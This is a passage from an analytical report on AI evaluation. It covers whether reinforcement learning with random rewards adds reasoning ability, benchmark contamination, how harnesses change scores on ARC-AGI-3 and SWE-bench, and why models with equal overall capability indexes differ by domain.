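The team traced much of Qwen's gain to its habit of writing Python code in its answers. Before training, the model did this in 65% of its answers, although it could not run the code and had to predict the output itself. Answers with code were right 60.9% of the time, compared with 28.0% for the rest. Training with random rewards raised the share of answers with code to about 95%. Making the model begin with "Let's solve this using Python" raised its score by 15 points without any training. The same sentence lowered the score of Llama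 3.1 8B Instruct from 36.8% to 15.2%, because that model had no effective coding habit to bring out.

Correct rewards may have done more than the other rewards. They also increased code use at first, but it later fell as the model became more accurate in ordinary language. On AIME 2025, whose problems were newer than the models' training data, correct rewards had a clear advantage, while the other rewards changed the score by between −0.4 and 4.5 points.

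A change of prompt alone could produce part of the gain. The Spurious Rewards team's follow-up, *Spurious Rewards and Spurious Prompts*, reports that placing meaningless filler text around each question raised the same model's MATH500 score by 19.4 points over Qwen's default prompt. Chandak, Goel and Prabhu examined seven widely shared papers on reinforcement learning, including *Spurious Rewards*, and found that most had reported scores for the untrained models well below those in official releases or standardized tests. In several cases, the untrained model did at least as well as the trained one when given a suitable prompt and settings, so a large reported gain from reinforcement learning can come partly from underestimating the untrained model.

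### Leaked questions

Contamination could also explain the Qwen results. In *Reasoning or Memorization?*, Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) gave models the first 60% of each MATH500 problem and let them continue. Qwen2.5-Math-7B reproduced the rest exactly for 54.6% of the problems, compared with 3.8% for Llama 3.1 8B. It also answered 53.6% of the truncated problems correctly. It completed none of the problems from a benchmark released in May 2025, after the Qwen model.

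Wu and colleagues generated new arithmetic problems with up to 20 steps to test random rewards without leaked questions. Correct rewards steadily improved Qwen2.5-Math-7B on these problems, random rewards gave no reliable gain, and rewards for wrong answers quickly ruined its performance. The team concludes that random rewards had mainly helped the model retrieve answers it had memorized. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) starts from the same hypothesis.

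A controlled experiment shows that post-training can make the effects of leaked test material reappear. In *The Impact of Post-training on Data Contamination*, Kocyigit and Yildirim (2026) continued the pretraining of four small Qwen and Gemma models on 25 billion tokens. They trained two copies of each model, and only one copy's data included the test questions and answers from GSM8K and MBPP, a programming benchmark, which appeared five times near the beginning. The leak raised scores at first, but by the end of pretraining the contaminated copies had almost no advantage.

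The researchers then trained both copies on the benchmarks' official practice questions, using either SFT or GRPO. The contaminated copies again scored higher, in most cases by 2 to 4 points. The extra advantage was limited to the leaked tests after SFT, but after GRPO a smaller advantage also appeared on related tests that had not leaked, so the model had apparently learned something more general from the leaked material. These differences are small, and the error estimates do not cover variation between training runs. Still, the experiment shows that an ability can seem absent before post-training and appear afterwards because the test leaked. Giving two models identical training won't necessarily cancel the advantage of the one that saw the test.

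### Gains on new problems

Contamination may not explain every gain from random rewards. In *Exploration vs Exploitation*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2025) found such gains in a version of Llama 3.1 8B distilled from DeepSeek-R1. Its MATH500 score rose from 65.6% to 76.6% within 100 steps, before one version of the training became unstable. The weaker Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B did not show similar gains, although it may have seen the same test questions as the larger version. Contamination could still have contributed to the Llama result, because the researchers report signs of MATH500 contamination in both the model's base and its teacher.

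Researchers also disagree about how random rewards work. GRPO's limit on each update, called clipping, is proportional to a token's current probability. With a limit of 20%, a token at 50% can rise only to 60%, while a token at 85% can rise to 100%. Shao and colleagues argue that this favors behavior that is already common, such as Qwen's use of code. But Chen and colleagues found that the limit affected at most 0.2% of tokens in Qwen's training, and that scores often improved without it.

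Their explanation is that a strong model produces fewer wrong answers for random rewards to reinforce. This explains the model's steadier training better than its improvement. GRPO compares answers within a group, so random rewards give correct answers no advantage on average, however strong the model is.

Mao, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Probe with Participation Trophies*, provide better evidence that the starting model matters. They compared two saved copies of OLMo 2 7B, one from the end of the main stage of pretraining and one from shortly after the developers switched to a smaller dataset with more mathematics and other task-focused material. They trained both copies on the same stored answers with the same random rewards, and tested them on newly generated arithmetic problems, which could not have leaked into the training data. When the later copy had written the stored answers, the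 earlier copy gained 2.9 points on average over 16 runs and the later copy gained 13.7.

The best of those runs raised the later copy's score from 13.5% to 57%. This figure overstates what random rewards can do, and the averages are a fairer measure, because an evaluator needs the correct answers to find the best run.

In another test, the team replaced the arithmetic problems with random tokens. Some runs still raised the model's score from 20.5% to as much as 68.5%, provided the prompt kept its instruction to solve a mathematics problem and show the reasoning. Without that instruction, the score never rose above 23%. The instruction evidently triggered useful behavior that training could strengthen even without a problem to solve.

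Correct rewards also had very different effects on models with equal scores. Two OLMo 2 checkpoints both started at 3.5%, but their best runs reached 8.5% and 55%. Mao and colleagues call what a model can attain with a stated kind and amount of training its "reachability", which is close to a ceiling. Even correct rewards barely helped early in pretraining, but they became effective later. Random rewards produced large gains in some runs, but only once the data included more task-focused material.

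*Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of research on faulty rewards, describes the dispute as unresolved because the studies used different prompts, clipping settings and models. Leaked questions probably explain much of Qwen's gain on MATH500, but they can't explain gains on newly generated problems. Random rewards carry no information about which answers are right, so large average gains from them must come mainly from what pretraining and the prompt supplied.

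### Reinforcement learning on the test questions

Wang and Heckel approached the question from the other direction. Instead of asking why trained models had improved, they gave the base models a small amount of reinforcement learning and checked whether the trained models still led. Their method, test-time RL alignment, has two stages:

1. The model trains with GRPO on a single question with a known answer. This mainly teaches it what the test expects.
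2. The model trains on the test questions without their answers. It writes 32 answers to each question, and those that agree with the most common answer earn a reward.

The researchers applied the method to Qwen2.5-Math-7B and to various versions that other teams had fine-tuned for reasoning. In published scores, the fine-tuned versions led the base model by 27 points on average. After every model received the same two-stage training, this lead almost disappeared, and the base model beat several of the fine-tuned versions. Tests with 1.5B models and on four mathematics benchmarks gave similar results. DeepSeek-R1-Distill kept a consistent lead, which fits Yue and colleagues' finding that distillation can add something that reinforcement learning on the same base model does not.

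A Llama model with 3 billion parameters showed the same pattern. On MATH500, the published scores were 0.6% for its base version and 50.0% for a version trained by reinforcement learning. After the two-stage training, the base version scored 40.5% and the reinforcement learning version scored 46.3%. The reinforcement learning version's score fell, perhaps because the published scores came from other teams' test settings. Differences in test settings may also explain some of the original 27-point lead among the Qwen models.

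One objection is that the procedure may itself teach the base model. Wang and Heckel checked one version of this by training on half of the MATH500 questions and testing on the other half. Accuracy was nearly the same on both halves, so the models had not simply settled on answers to particular questions. But they may still have become better at mathematics in general.

The rewards limit what the second stage can teach, because they come from the model's own answers. Suppose a model answers 17 in 40% of its attempts and gives many different numbers in the rest. Training on the most common answer can push 17 toward 100%. This raises the score on that question by up to 60 points without any outside information if 17 is correct, but reinforces the mistake if it is wrong. The model may still learn to reason more carefully, and whether greater consistency counts as a new ability is partly a matter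 of definition.

The first stage can be essential. On a clinical diagnosis benchmark, a small Qwen model that skipped it ended up predicting appendicitis in 99.93% of its answers, because unanimous agreement on any diagnosis earned full reward. With both stages, Google's MedGemma 4B rose from 69.4% to 86% on the same benchmark.

The mathematics results have two other limits. The researchers capped answers at about 3,000 tokens, which may have held back models trained to reason at length. Shao and colleagues also found that training on one example or on majority answers often failed to improve models outside the Qwen family, so a base model that lags after such training may still have unused ability.

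The results show that many elaborate training recipes left their models little better than a base model given one labeled example and some reinforcement learning. They are weaker evidence that reinforcement learning teaches nothing, because the base model caught up through reinforcement learning.

### Signs of added ability

The arithmetic experiment by Wu and colleagues offers some evidence that reinforcement learning can add ability. After training with correct rewards, Qwen2.5-Math-7B scored higher on new multi-step problems than the best of 16 attempts by the same model before this training. The researchers believe the model learned to apply its reliable single-step arithmetic to longer calculations. Llama 3.1 8B Instruct received the same training but did not beat its own earlier best-of-16 score.

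The reward probably helped, because it gave partial credit based on how close an answer was. The correct answers often had many decimal places, so the model would almost never have matched one exactly, and a reward for exact matches would have given GRPO almost nothing to learn from. With partial credit, training could start from near misses and improve on them.

Sixteen attempts are too few to prove that an ability is new, since a model that succeeds in 1% of attempts will usually fail all sixteen. The comparison would be much stronger if the model had failed thousands of attempts before reinforcement learning.

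The results of Yue and colleagues also include some small exceptions. After 150 training steps, Qwen2.5-7B scored slightly higher than its base version on MATH500, even with 256 attempts per problem. In a published sample of 50 programming problems, the trained model solved 20 and the starting model solved 23, but one of the 20 was a problem the starting model had not solved, which could easily be luck. On AIME 2024, the base model solved 23 problems, including all 19 that the trained model solved.

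### When a gain counts as new ability

A language model gives almost every possible answer some tiny probability, so the base model could have produced nearly any answer. In *On Distinguishing Capability Elicitation from Capability Creation in Post-Training*, Li and Liu (2026) propose a more practical criterion based on a model's "accessible support", the behaviors it can produce within a finite budget of attempts, search and training. Under this criterion, post-training elicits a capability if it makes behavior within this range more likely, and creates one if it extends the range.

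Their argument uses a standard result about reinforcement learning with a penalty for moving away from the base model. If R is the reward for an answer and β is the strength of the penalty, the ideal outcome of training is

new probability ∝ old probability × e^(R/β)

Suppose correct answers earn 1, wrong answers earn 0 and β is 0.1. Training then multiplies the odds of a correct answer by e¹⁰, or about 22,000. This raises a success rate of 0.1% to about 96%, which would look like a new ability on an ordinary test, but it raises a rate of one in a billion to only 0.002%. Many training runs, including those by Yue and colleagues, leave out the penalty, so the formula does not strictly limit them. But they still need some successful or partly successful attempts to reward.

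Li and Liu divide tasks into four groups: those the base model already does regularly, those it does rarely, those where it can't get through a long chain of steps, and those where it has no usable starting point. Training on the first two groups is elicitation. To show that a task belongs to the second group, an evaluator has to find successes in a larger sample of the base model's attempts.

The third kind is the hardest to classify. Suppose a task takes 20 steps and the model gets each one right half the time. It will finish about once in a million attempts. If training raises the success rate for each step to 95%, the model will finish about 36% of the time. Before training, the model could already do each step, but it was unlikely to complete the whole task in any ordinary number of attempts. By Li and Liu's criterion, the improvement counts as new ability if the budget is a thousand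 attempts and as elicitation if it is ten million.

Li and Liu accept that reinforcement learning can help create abilities, but they credit what accompanies the reward, such as search that keeps promising partial solutions, credit for useful steps, tools, or information from an environment. Their criterion helps organize evidence but has no agreed method of measurement. Its main practical use is to require anyone who claims a new ability to state how many attempts the base model had and under what conditions.

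### From small models to leading ones

The experiments in this section used models with at most 32 billion parameters, and most used 8 billion or fewer. Nearly all tested short problems with answers that a program could check. Shao and colleagues hypothesize that reinforcement learning brings out latent reasoning without teaching it, but they limit this claim to the amounts of computation that open-source projects use. Yue and colleagues leave open whether much more training would let a model surpass its base version at large k, and they suggest that repeated interaction with an environment could help.

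Leading developers train on far more tasks, and many of those tasks let the model use tools, see the results and try again. These are the conditions under which Li and Liu expect new abilities. A stronger base model also succeeds at least occasionally on more tasks, so reinforcement learning has more successes to reinforce. The small-model results therefore don't set an upper limit on what reinforcement learning can add.

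Outsiders cannot easily repeat the pass@k comparison on leading closed models, because it requires the base version. Even for the developers, a thousand attempts at a task that takes an agent hours could cost more than the result is worth. Some lessons from the small models should still apply. Pass@1 can jump without the model becoming able to solve a wider range of problems, and a gain on an old public benchmark may come partly from leaked questions. But a 7B model's failure to widen its range after 450 steps on 2,000 mathematics problems is weak evidence about a model that trains for months on programming, research and computer use.

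## How much does the software around the model change its score?

In September 2026, one leading model's best score on a benchmark of puzzle games was 37 points higher in one harness than in another. In coding tests of leading models, swapping harnesses has usually changed the average score by about 2 points or less, which is hard to tell from chance. The largest effects arise when a harness discards information the model needs or can't read the model's output. Models may also do better in harnesses like the ones they trained in, but the evidence comes almost entirely from smaller open models.

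### GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3

ARC-AGI-3 is a benchmark of turn-based puzzle games that come without instructions, so the player has to work out the rules and the goal by playing. Its score measures how efficiently a model uses its actions compared with people.

*OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, a report by ARC Prize, the nonprofit that runs the benchmark, gives the model's scores in two harnesses. The Standard harness gives every model the same minimal interface, and the model carries forward only the notes it chooses to keep. The Provider Adapter uses features that the model's developer designed for long conversations. For Astra, it preserves the model's hidden reasoning between requests and compacts long conversations into summaries. The table shows the scores in percent and the costs to the nearest thousand dollars at each reasoning effort setting, which controls how much the model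 reasons before it acts.

| Reasoning effort | Standard score | Adapter score | Difference in points | Standard cost | Adapter cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7 | 98.6 | 35.9 | $26,000 | $17,000 |
| Extra high | 59.3 | 98.4 | 39.1 | $37,000 | $18,000 |
| High | 54.8 | 99.9 | 45.1 | $41,000 | $19,000 |
| Medium | 38.6 | 98.4 | 59.8 | $48,000 | $19,000 |
| Low | 17.5 | 98.0 | 80.5 | $38,000 | $21,000 |
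| None | 35.2 | 96.7 | 61.5 | $50,000 | $23,000 |

Astra scored 34 points higher in the Adapter with reasoning effort set to none than in the Standard harness at maximum effort. The same model produced both columns, so a missing ability can't explain the difference. If the effort budget includes the Adapter, Astra's elicitation gap in the Standard harness was at least 37 points at maximum reasoning effort. The small differences within the Adapter column probably mean little, because ARC Prize bases each score on a single run.

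*How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (OpenAI, 2026) had described the likely cause in July. OpenAI's earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, had scored only 7.8%. The official harness discarded the model's hidden reasoning after every action, so Sol could still see its past moves and some brief notes, but not the plans behind them. Once the conversation passed 175,000 characters, the harness also dropped the oldest messages. A model that works out on turn 12 that a blue tile opens a distant door has to work it out again on turn 13 unless it writes this down, and later it may no longer see the turn on which the door opened. When OpenAI retained the reasoning and compacted the history, Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and it used about a sixth as many output tokens.

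Preserving hidden reasoning probably explains only part of the Adapter's effect. With reasoning effort set to none, Astra should have had little hidden reasoning to preserve, yet the Adapter still raised its score by 61.5 points. Much of that gain presumably came from better handling of the rest of the conversation. In the Standard harness, Astra scored higher with effort set to none than with effort set to low, perhaps because it did more of its thinking in notes that the harness kept.

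### A comparison across two harnesses

The press widely compared Astra's 99.9% with Sol's 7.8%, but Astra's score came from the Adapter and Sol's from the Standard harness. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* acknowledges that the site had published this comparison itself. Astra's best score in the Standard harness was 62.7%, still 55 points above Sol's. The other 37 points of the apparent 92-point lead came from using Astra's best Adapter score instead. Sol's 38.3% can't stand in for its missing Adapter score, because OpenAI measured it on the public games and Astra's scores come from a separate, semi-private set.

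A similar mismatch appeared in July, when The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* compared Sol's 38.3% with 30.2% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5. Opus 5's score came from the official leaderboard, so the two models were tested with different harnesses and on different games. Opus 5 could also score much higher. According to TNW, Nvidia later built a harness in which it cleared every level.

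ARC Prize has since committed to reporting both kinds of result with clear labels. But the summary table in its *Results* still gives one unlabeled ARC-AGI-3 score per model. In November 2026 the table showed 99.95% for GPT-6 and 7.78% for GPT-5.6, which repeats the faulty comparison.

### A shared interface or the provider's own

ARC Prize defends the Standard harness as a way to compare models from different companies under the same conditions. The harness gives a model everything it needs to solve the games, and ARC Prize believes a future artificial general intelligence should be able to solve them with that. A shared harness also keeps engineers from building their own knowledge of a game into the software. The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans* describes a test in which Claude Opus 4.6 scored 97.1% on a familiar game with a handmade harness and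 0% on an unfamiliar game.

The Provider Adapter is a different kind of help. According to The Decoder, ARC Prize co-founder François Chollet said in response to OpenAI's results that harnesses containing knowledge of the benchmark are off limits, but general settings available to every customer are acceptable. OpenAI argues that evaluators should use such settings because ChatGPT and its coding product Codex use them too, so a test without them measures a setup that most of OpenAI's users never encounter. This is a good argument for a buyer who will use those products or settings, but a company that runs several providers' models through one simple interface may get results closer to the Standard score.

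Models tested through the same interface can still have different elicitation gaps. A model that does most of its thinking in hidden reasoning loses more when the harness discards that reasoning than a model that writes its plans in its notes. Letting each provider use its own settings reduces this problem but creates what Chollet called "a potential parity issue". He considers that acceptable if ARC Prize reports the settings and costs.

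Astra's 99.9% shows that the games are within its ability, and its 62.7% shows how well it can play when it has to manage its own memory through written notes. The Standard harness also leaves more room to tell strong models apart. Astra's scores there varied by 45 points across all levels of reasoning effort, compared with only about 3 points in the Adapter.

### Coding agents in different harnesses

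In METR's 2024 experiments on coding agents, described earlier, post-training instead made more difference than the harness. It added about 25 points to GPT-4's success rate, compared with 8 for METR's improvements to the harness. Replacing GPT-3.5 Turbo with GPT-4 in METR's best harness raised the success rate by about as much as post-training did. In that harness, the model proposed eight actions at every step, and a second model, trained on almost 9,000 human ratings, picked one. It was much easier to lower the success rate by changing the harness than to raise it. With the same model, two open-source harnesses, AutoGPT and a version of ReAct, did noticeably worse than METR's simplest one.

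Commercial harnesses have since become much more elaborate, but *Measuring time horizon using Claude Code and Codex* (METR, 2026) found that they did not clearly lengthen a model's time horizon, which is the length of task, measured by how long it takes a person, that the model completes about half the time. METR tested Claude Opus 4.5 in Anthropic's Claude Code and in a simple loop of actions and results. It also tested GPT-5 in Codex and in Triframe, a general harness that compares several possible actions before each step. When METR resampled the results to estimate the uncertainty, Claude Code beat the simple loop in 50.7% of samples, and Codex beat Triframe in 14.5%. Neither difference was statistically significant.

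These products mostly serve people who check in on the work, but METR's tasks run without a user. GPT-5 in Codex sometimes ended a run by offering to do more, though no user was there to reply.

A difference between two harnesses means little unless it is larger than the difference between two runs of the same one. Liu and Han (2026), in *What Does a Harness Buy?*, tested seven models in three harnesses on SWE-bench Verified and repeated many of the runs without changing anything. On the 45 hardest tasks, repeating a run typically changed the pass-or-fail result on 13% of tasks. Swapping the harness also changed 13%, and swapping the model changed 26%. The next table gives the percentage of tasks solved in a first run on the larger, easier set of about 445 tasks. Claude Opus 5.5's row covers the 391 it completed in all three harnesses.

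| Model | mini-SWE-agent | Claude Code | OpenCode |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 93.1 | 95.1 | 93.4 |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 82.7 | 82.7 | 82.9 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 79.3 | 78.2 | 70.1 |
| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | 71.5 | 69.7 | 66.6 |

Mini-SWE-agent gives the model a single command-line tool and no help with long histories, yet its average score was within about 0.2 points of Claude Code's. On a second run with DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, mini-SWE-agent scored 3.4 points below OpenCode. That run alone would have suggested a harness effect, but when Liu and Han combined both runs, the difference was 1.8 points and not statistically significant.

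The low score of Qwen3.8-27B in OpenCode looks like a real harness effect. When a response hits the length limit, Claude Code prompts the model to continue, but OpenCode doesn't. Hitting the limit ended 34 of Qwen's attempts in OpenCode, and 33 of those failed. Raising the limit improved results on the affected tasks, but the improvement was not quite statistically significant. But on the 45 hardest tasks, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash scored 14 points higher in OpenCode than in mini-SWE-agent, so neither harness is always better.

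Memory can matter as much in coding as in games when space is short. *Same Model, Different Harness* (Lewis, 2026) limited a model's context to 20,480 tokens and compared two harnesses. One supplied the conversation in order, while the other shortened old tool results as the context filled up and intervened when the model got stuck. The second harness raised the number of complete solutions from 43 to 72 out of 169. This helps explain why the harness affects scores less on SWE-bench than on ARC-AGI-3. Current models usually have enough room for a SWE-bench task, so most harnesses preserve what the model needs, and further refinements add little to the score. They can still affect the cost, which differed by a factor of three to four between harnesses for one of Liu and Han's models.

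### Does a model do best in the harness it trained in?

OpenAI says it trains its models with retained reasoning and compaction, so the Adapter suits Astra's post-training as well as OpenAI's products. We can't tell from the ARC-AGI-3 scores how much Astra's familiarity with this setup matters, because any player would do worse after losing its memory, whatever its training.

A more direct test is to run a model in both its developer's harness and a neutral one. *Harness or Model?* (Arjmandi, 2026) did this with Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 on 80 private coding tasks. Opus 4.8 scored 1.25 points lower in Anthropic's harness than in the neutral one, and GPT-5.5 scored 1.25 points higher in OpenAI's. The uncertainty range for Opus ran from 10 points lower to 7.5 points higher, so Anthropic's harness could still have a moderate effect in either direction.

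Opus's average combined two opposite results. In Anthropic's harness, Opus did 9 points worse on 61 tasks from real software projects and 24 points better on 19 programming contest problems. Arjmandi divided the tasks this way only after seeing the results, so the pattern needs a new test. In Liu and Han's study, Opus 5.5 led by about 2 points in Claude Code on the larger set and had no lead on the hardest tasks.

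There is no good evidence that leading models consistently score higher in the harnesses they were trained in, but there is little evidence either way. Outsiders usually don't know which harnesses a model was trained in, and they can't retrain it in another one. Some developers also vary the harness during training, as Moonshot AI did with Kimi K3, which should make a model less dependent on any one harness.

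The evidence is stronger for open models that researchers fine-tuned on recorded work from one harness. *DCAS* (Thangarajah, Chen and Hassan, 2026) compared several such models with the models they started from. Two of the fine-tuned models, SWE-Lego and Nebius, were trained on recordings from the OpenHands harness. The table gives their scores on SWE-bench Verified, in percent, before and after fine-tuning.

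| Harness | SWE-Lego, before | SWE-Lego, after | Nebius, before | Nebius, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenHands | 29.0 | 52.6 | 25.2 | 49.7 |
| Claude Code | 23.2 | 44.2 | 26.8 | 46.0 |
| OpenCode | 18.4 | 8.4 | 27.6 | 35.8 |
| mini-SWE-agent | 8.0 | 37.6 | 14.0 | 20.4 |

Nebius gained 24.5 points in OpenHands but only 6.4 in mini-SWE-agent. SWE-Lego got worse in OpenCode because it wrote its commands in a format that OpenCode couldn't read, so most of its attempts contained no usable action. Fine-tuning caused this elicitation gap, since the starting model had scored 18.4% in OpenCode.

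Thangarajah and colleagues conclude that fine-tuning ties a model to the conventions of its training harness. The table supports this only in part. SWE-Lego's largest gain was in mini-SWE-agent, a harness it had not been trained in, and its starting model already scored almost three quarters lower there than in OpenHands. Most of the OpenHands scores come from earlier reports rather than the team's own runs, so differences in test settings may have widened the gap.

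The training method also seems to matter. In *Synthetic Sandbox for Training Machine Learning Engineering Agents* (2026), a 30B model trained by imitation produced a valid submission 17.7% of the time in an unfamiliar harness, compared with 83.9% for a version trained with reinforcement learning. This fits the earlier finding that training a model to imitate solutions can hurt its performance on other tasks more than reinforcement learning does.

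Results from training in several harnesses, an obvious remedy, are mixed so far. Le, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Harness Reinforcement Learning for Coding Agents*, trained Qwen3-8B on attempts from four harnesses. Its average score in those harnesses rose by less than a point, and its score in a fifth harness not used in training didn't improve significantly. The gain was too small for the experiment to show whether such training transfers. The choice of harness mattered more, with average scores ranging from 2.1% in one to 9.3% in another.

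*DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026) reports better results for a much stronger model, whose abilities carry over well between harnesses. Its developers link this to the variety of tools and formats in its training data. Liu and Han's tests partly support this. Their data on the larger task set rule out a difference of more than about 3 points between any two of the three harnesses, but this same model showed the 14-point difference on the hardest tasks.

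## Why do models with equal overall scores differ on particular kinds of work?

An overall score is a type of average, so strength on some tasks can make up for weakness on others. In late 2026, the best models from OpenAI and Anthropic were nearly level on a widely used index. OpenAI's did especially well in mathematics, while Anthropic's did better in software engineering and on a set of tasks from a research organization's daily work. Different post-training choices probably explain some of this. Outsiders can't say how much, because developers don't publish the mix of tasks they train on.

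### How the index combines benchmarks

The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) comes from Epoch AI, a research organization that studies trends in AI. It puts models and benchmarks on the same scale. Each benchmark has a difficulty, D, and a slope, a. A model with capability C then has an expected score of

score = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(C − D)))

A model whose capability equals a benchmark's difficulty should score 50%. If the difficulty D is 150 and the slope a is 0.1, models at 140, 150 and 160 should score 27%, 50% and 73%. With a slope of 0.3, they should score 5%, 50% and 95%. The steeper benchmark separates these three models better, but it barely separates a model at 170 from one at 180, since both score almost 100%.

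A program chooses all the capabilities, difficulties and slopes together so that the expected scores come as close as possible to the real ones. The index can therefore compare two models that never took the same test, as long as other models' scores link their benchmarks. The scale is arbitrary, so Epoch fixed it by setting Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. When Epoch launched the index, a 5-point gain corresponded to roughly a doubling of METR's time horizon.

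Epoch AI also calculates separate indexes for mathematics and software engineering. A mathematics index of 160 means a model does as well on mathematics benchmarks as a typical model with a general ECI of 160.

Two models can have the same overall score but different strengths. Suppose a mathematics benchmark and a coding benchmark both have a difficulty of 150 and a slope of 0.1. Model A scores 73% in mathematics and 50% in coding, and model B scores the reverse. Each model has an index of 160 in its stronger subject and 150 in the other, and a general index of about 155.

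### What the overall score leaves out

Principal component analysis (PCA) finds the main patterns in a table of models and scores. Here is a small invented table.

| Model | Coding | Mathematics | Average | Coding minus mathematics |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 40 | 50 | 45 | −10 |
| B | 50 | 40 | 45 | 10 |
| C | 70 | 80 | 75 | −10 |
| D | 80 | 70 | 75 | 10 |

In this table, the first component weights both subjects equally, so it ranks the models by their average score. It accounts for 90% of the variance. The second component captures as much of the remaining variance as possible while staying uncorrelated with the first. Here it is the difference between the coding and mathematics scores, and it accounts for the other 10%. The first component doesn't help someone choose between C and D, because those two models differ only in the second.

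Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness*, from late 2025, applied this method to real scores. It covered benchmarks created since 2023 and models with at least eight scores. It used each model's best result across reasoning settings, which removes one source of elicitation gaps. Many models lacked scores on some benchmarks, so Epoch estimated each missing score from the five most similar models.

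The first component explained about half the variance. Its weights were all positive and fairly similar, so it resembles an ordinary average. Epoch compared the other components with ones computed from random tables of the same shape. The second was borderline significant, and the rest were no larger than noise would produce. These are the benchmarks with the largest weights in the second component.

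| Benchmark | What it tests | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| The Agent Company | Office work in a simulated company | 0.42 |
| OSUniverse | Operating a computer | 0.37 |
| OSWorld | Operating a computer | 0.35 |
| Factorio Learning Environment | Building factories in a video game | 0.33 |
| FrontierMath Tier 4 | Research-level mathematics | −0.26 |
| VPCT | Physical reasoning from pictures | −0.28 |
| VideoMME | Questions about videos | −0.35 |

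A model ranks high on this component if, relative to its overall level, it is better at agentic tasks, where it works through many steps with tools, and worse at vision and advanced mathematics. When the analyst's colleague saw the component's weights, he or she said, "it's Claude". The five highest models were all Claude models, from Claude 3.5 Sonnet to Claude Opus 4. The five lowest were all from OpenAI: GPT-5, o4-mini, GPT-4o-mini and two versions of GPT-4o.

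The estimated scores may have exaggerated this pattern. The models most similar to a Claude model are often other Claude models, so filling in missing scores from similar models can make a company's models look more alike than they are. However, PCA had no information about who made each model, and the result matches Anthropic's well-known focus on agentic coding.

### One ability or many

Epoch AI offers two explanations for the large first component. In a "deep" world, one underlying ability governs performance on tasks that seem unrelated, so improving it improves performance on all of them. In a "contingent" world, models have many separate abilities, and developers must work on each one separately. Scores still rise together because customers want models that can do many things, so developers work on all these abilities at once.

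Benchmark tables would look much the same whether training on one kind of task transfers widely or developers have to train each skill separately. Epoch counts the Claude component, the pattern of strengths that distinguishes Anthropic's models, as slight evidence that skills need separate training, since those models had become excellent at agentic coding without becoming exceptional at advanced mathematics. Developers' heavy spending on specialized training tasks also supports this view, but less clearly than it may seem, because they could be buying those tasks even if training on them transfers widely.

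Model size complicates both accounts. In *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, Kearns (2025) found that the dominant factor in scores from a public leaderboard of open models appeared to reflect model size. When Kearns used a statistical model that separates size from ability, that factor disappeared, and the new ability estimates predicted scores on unfamiliar benchmarks better than an existing method based on size and principal component analysis. A dominant factor may therefore mean only that the data include both large and small models. This doesn't show whether models have one general ability or many separate ones, because extra size could improve either.

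Epoch proposes testing the two accounts with an uncontaminated benchmark of something unusual. Scores on it should rise with general capability in a deep world, even though nobody trained for it, and lag in a contingent one. But outsiders don't know what is unusual for a model because they don't know what was in its training data. Benchmarks on which the best models do badly also attract more attention, which could make lagging abilities look more common than they are.

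A developer could run a cleaner experiment by leaving one kind of task out of post-training and measuring how much the model still improves on it. In the similar small-model experiments described earlier, some gains carried over to other domains and others barely did. In the fine-tuning study of 61 open models, preparing the models equally increased the first component's share, so some of their apparent specialization came only from uneven preparation. Models seem to share a broad general improvement, along with narrower gains that depend on what each developer trained.

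The answer affects forecasts of progress as well as comparisons between models. If the contingent account is mostly right, developers have to pay for each improvement separately, and models will keep improving at all kinds of work only while developers can afford to work on all of them.

### How well one benchmark predicts another

Epoch AI has also measured how similarly its benchmarks rank models, using Spearman's rank correlation, which, like Kendall's tau, ranges from −1 to 1. The median across pairs of benchmarks was 0.73. It was 0.79 for pairs in the same category, such as mathematics or coding, and 0.68 for pairs in different categories. The methods notes assign these last two figures the other way round, but Epoch describes correlations across categories as "nearly as high" as those within them, which is true only if 0.79 is the same-category figure.

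If scores are roughly normally distributed, two benchmarks in the same category rank about 80% of model pairs in the same order, compared with about 75% for two benchmarks in different categories. Knowing that two benchmarks both test mathematics therefore only slightly helps predict whether the model that scores higher on one will also score higher on the other.

The data are limited, since some pairs of benchmarks had only five models in common. Agreement between benchmarks also depends on the range of models tested. METR's time horizon results run from GPT-2 XL, a 2019 model, to Claude Opus 4.5, and almost any test would rank GPT-2 XL lower. A benchmark that covers only a year or so of releases lacks such easy comparisons, so its rankings can differ more from those of other benchmarks. Anyone choosing among the current leaders is also comparing models with similar overall scores, so differences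 in profile make up more of what separates them.

A summer 2026 extension of the index replaced the single capability with four: fluid intelligence (mostly abstract puzzles), scientific knowledge and reasoning, agentic capabilities, and older question-answering tests. Scores on each benchmark depend on a weighted sum of the four. This version predicted left-out scores much better than a single number did. It also included human test-takers, who tend to find abstract puzzles easy and graduate-level science hard, while many models show the reverse.

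The number and meaning of the axes are less certain than the improvement in prediction. Only 6% of the possible combinations of test-taker and benchmark had a score. Repeated fits of the index produced consistent axes only after the researchers assumed that human experts do at least as well as non-experts on every skill, and that new versions of a model usually improve on old ones. A single ability can't explain the scores, but the scores are too sparse to show that there are exactly four abilities.

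### GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable

When OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, it went to the top of Epoch's overall index with 166, ahead of Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 with 164. Lee reports in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* that Astra set a record of 170 on the separate mathematics index but scored 164 on the software engineering index, below Fable's 167. Astra's coding was therefore typical of a model with a slightly lower overall score, while Fable's was typical of a model with a slightly higher one.

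These differences are small. By the rule of thumb from the index's launch, Astra's overall lead of 2 points would correspond to tasks about a third longer. Epoch also refits the whole index as new results arrive, so scores can move without any change to the models. By October 23, Astra stood at 169 and Fable 5.1 at 166 (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). The lead had changed by only a point, so it is safer to compare scores from the same date than scores published weeks apart.

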